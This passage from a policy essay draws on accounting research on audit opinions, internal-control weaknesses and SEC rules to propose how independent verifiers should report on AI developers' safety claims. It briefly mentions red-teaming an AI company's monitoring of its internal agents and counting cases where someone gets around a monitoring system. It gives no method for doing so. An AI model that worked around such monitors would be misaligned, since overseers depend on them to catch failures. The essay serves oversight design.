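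In data from 1996 to 2015, however, a model based on financial ratios predicted corporate defaults about as well as going-concern opinions alone did (Gutiérrez Caro, 2020, *Do going concern opinions provide incremental information to predict corporate defaults?*). The two identified partly different companies, and adding the opinions to a model that already used ratios and market prices increased the number of defaults it predicted by 4.4%, without more false alarms.

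This is a modest result for auditors who have months of access to a company's books. But the model's ratios come from audited accounts, so it depends on auditors' work even where it seems to replace them. Readers of AI evaluations could not build a similar model from the published evidence, because there is no standard set of audited figures for predicting whether a developer's safeguards will fail.

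### Adverse opinions on internal controls

Companies' internal controls, such as a rule that two people must approve a payment, are the nearest thing in accounting to an AI developer's safeguards. American standards require an auditor to issue an adverse opinion on the controls if they have even one material weakness, which is a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility that a material error would get through.

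The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers to evaluate and report on their company's internal controls (section 302) and auditors to give a separate opinion on them, usually in the annual report (section 404). Beneish, Billings and Hodder (2008) compared 330 companies that disclosed weaknesses under section 302 with 383 that did so under section 404. Share prices fell 1.8% on average after the managers' disclosures, and the companies' cost of equity, the return that investors demand for holding the shares, rose by about 0.7 percentage points. The audited disclosures had no noticeable effect on either.

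Investors reacted to the managers' disclosures and not the auditors' opinions, perhaps because the opinions mostly concerned large companies, about which investors already knew a great deal. Managers also had a reason to disclose a weakness before the auditor did. Beneish and colleagues found that prices fell less after a section 302 disclosure if the company had a high-quality auditor. Hammersley, Myers and Shakespeare (2008) found that the reaction depended on the kind of weakness and on how vaguely the company described it. A developer that reports "some issues with monitoring" may therefore worry readers more than one that explains the fault.

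Researchers disagree about the longer-term cost. Companies with section 404 weaknesses tend to be smaller, weaker financially, more complex and faster growing, so investors would demand a higher return anyway. After allowing for these differences, Ogneva, Subramanyam and Raghunandan (2007) found that the companies did not have a higher cost of equity. Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues (2009) partly avoided this problem by following the same companies over time. When an auditor's opinion confirmed that controls had improved or deteriorated, the cost of equity changed by between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. If that is right, fixing a weakness can pay for itself, and a developer whose safeguards improved would have a reason to invite the verifier back.

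A warning about weak controls is most useful before anything has gone wrong, but auditors have a poor record of giving one that early. Rice and Weber (2012) examined companies that had to correct their accounts because of errors they later linked to weak controls. Only about a third had reported the weakness while the accounts were still wrong. For the rest, any warning came after the error was known. A clean opinion on controls therefore often meant that nobody had found the weakness yet. Because the sample includes only companies that had to correct their accounts, it does not show how often an early warning led a company to fix a weakness in time.

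Auditors may recognise a weak control more easily once they know what got past it. A verifier of AI safeguards can rely less on hindsight by attacking the safeguards instead of reading about them, as a METR employee did when testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. The verifier should also state whether it found each weakness through its own tests or only after an incident, because a weakness found through testing is much stronger evidence that it searches well.

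### Why Americans rarely see a qualified opinion on accounts

Readers of American company accounts almost never see a qualified or adverse opinion, because the SEC generally does not accept accounts that carry one. A company that disagrees with its auditor has to correct the figures, persuade the auditor or miss its filing deadline. If it misses the deadline for long enough, it can lose its stock market listing, so most disputes end in a correction and a clean opinion. The SEC does accept going-concern warnings and adverse opinions on controls, neither of which means the published figures are wrong.

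The University of Texas at Austin's *Investors May Be Missing Hidden Warnings in Audit Reports* (2015) describes research on the explanatory language that auditors add to clean opinions. This language is not supposed to signal a greater risk of error, but companies whose reports contained it were significantly more likely to have to correct their accounts later. The researchers' explanation is that auditors who still have doubts have no other practical way to communicate the risk.

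Investors do not seem to react immediately to explanatory language in audit reports. El Badlaoui and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Czerney and colleagues of 37,147 American observations, which found no reaction in the three days around publication but did find one over a much longer period. When a regulator forbids auditors to express a reservation openly, some evidently express it in a form that readers overlook.

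#### Whether an AI law should copy the SEC

There is a good case for making developers correct false claims before publishing them. A water company would rather read a true claim than a false one followed by an adverse opinion, especially since many customers will see only the claim. Dunmore AI claims that its model succeeded in under 10% of runs in every family of attacks. If the rate for one family was really 16%, the company could easily change the claim to "under 20%" and get a clean opinion.

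But readers would then learn nothing about the verifier. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 claims are false and the Pell Institute detects 160 of them. If the developers correct those 160 claims and resubmit them, the public sees 1,000 clean opinions, of which 40, or 4%, are wrong. A verifier that approves everything would produce the same public record, but 200 of its opinions would be wrong. Readers of American accounts can rely on regulators who inspect auditors and on lawsuits that expose them, but AI has little of either.

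A ban on modified opinions also works only if the company has to publish something. A listed company must file accounts, so it has to act when the SEC refuses a modified opinion. A developer with no such duty could simply drop the claim, and the public would never learn that it had failed. Some problems also can't be corrected. If a developer has lost the logs of 60 runs, rewording the claim won't recover what was in them. And where experts disagree about the risk of losing control of a model, requiring a clean opinion would only hide the disagreement.

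A better rule for AI would copy part of the American system. Developers should have to correct any factual error in a claim before using the claim to sell or release a model, and the verifier should publish a short list of what changed and why. METR already does something similar when it publishes reviews of both the original and revised versions of a report. The law should let verifiers openly qualify or disclaim an opinion when evidence is missing. It should also let developers publish adverse opinions on safeguards, as the SEC does for opinions on controls, so that readers can see whether the next opinion is better.

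### What carries over to AI

As with key audit matters, weak price reactions to modified audit opinions are poor evidence that readers would ignore AI verifiers. Investors can see the accounts, while readers of an opinion on a confidential evaluation may otherwise have only the developer's claim.

The Chinese evidence suggests that inexperienced readers can learn what a modified opinion means, but those investors took a year or more to do so, and they learned by losing money. A legislator who misreads an opinion on an AI model doesn't lose money and so won't learn this way. Verifiers should therefore explain in every modified opinion what it means for someone relying on the claim, at least until readers are familiar with such opinions.

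Share prices would be a poor measure even for publicly traded AI developers. A price reflects what shareholders expect to gain or lose, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. An adverse opinion could even raise the price if the verifier found a model too capable for its safeguards and investors focused mainly on the capability. Insurance premiums or customers' purchasing decisions would be more informative, though they change slowly and companies seldom publish them.

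Measuring accuracy will be harder still. At the American bankruptcy rate of 0.45% a year, researchers need about 2,200 annual opinions to observe ten failures. They can collect that many because thousands of listed companies file accounts every year and bankruptcies are public. AI verifiers review only a handful of developers, and a catastrophe may be rarer than a bankruptcy and harder to trace to the weakness that caused it. For opinions on safeguards, it would be more practical to count smaller failures, such as when someone finds a way around a monitoring system within six months of a clean opinion. Developers would have to report those failures to somebody outside the company, or the verifiers' record would look better than it was.
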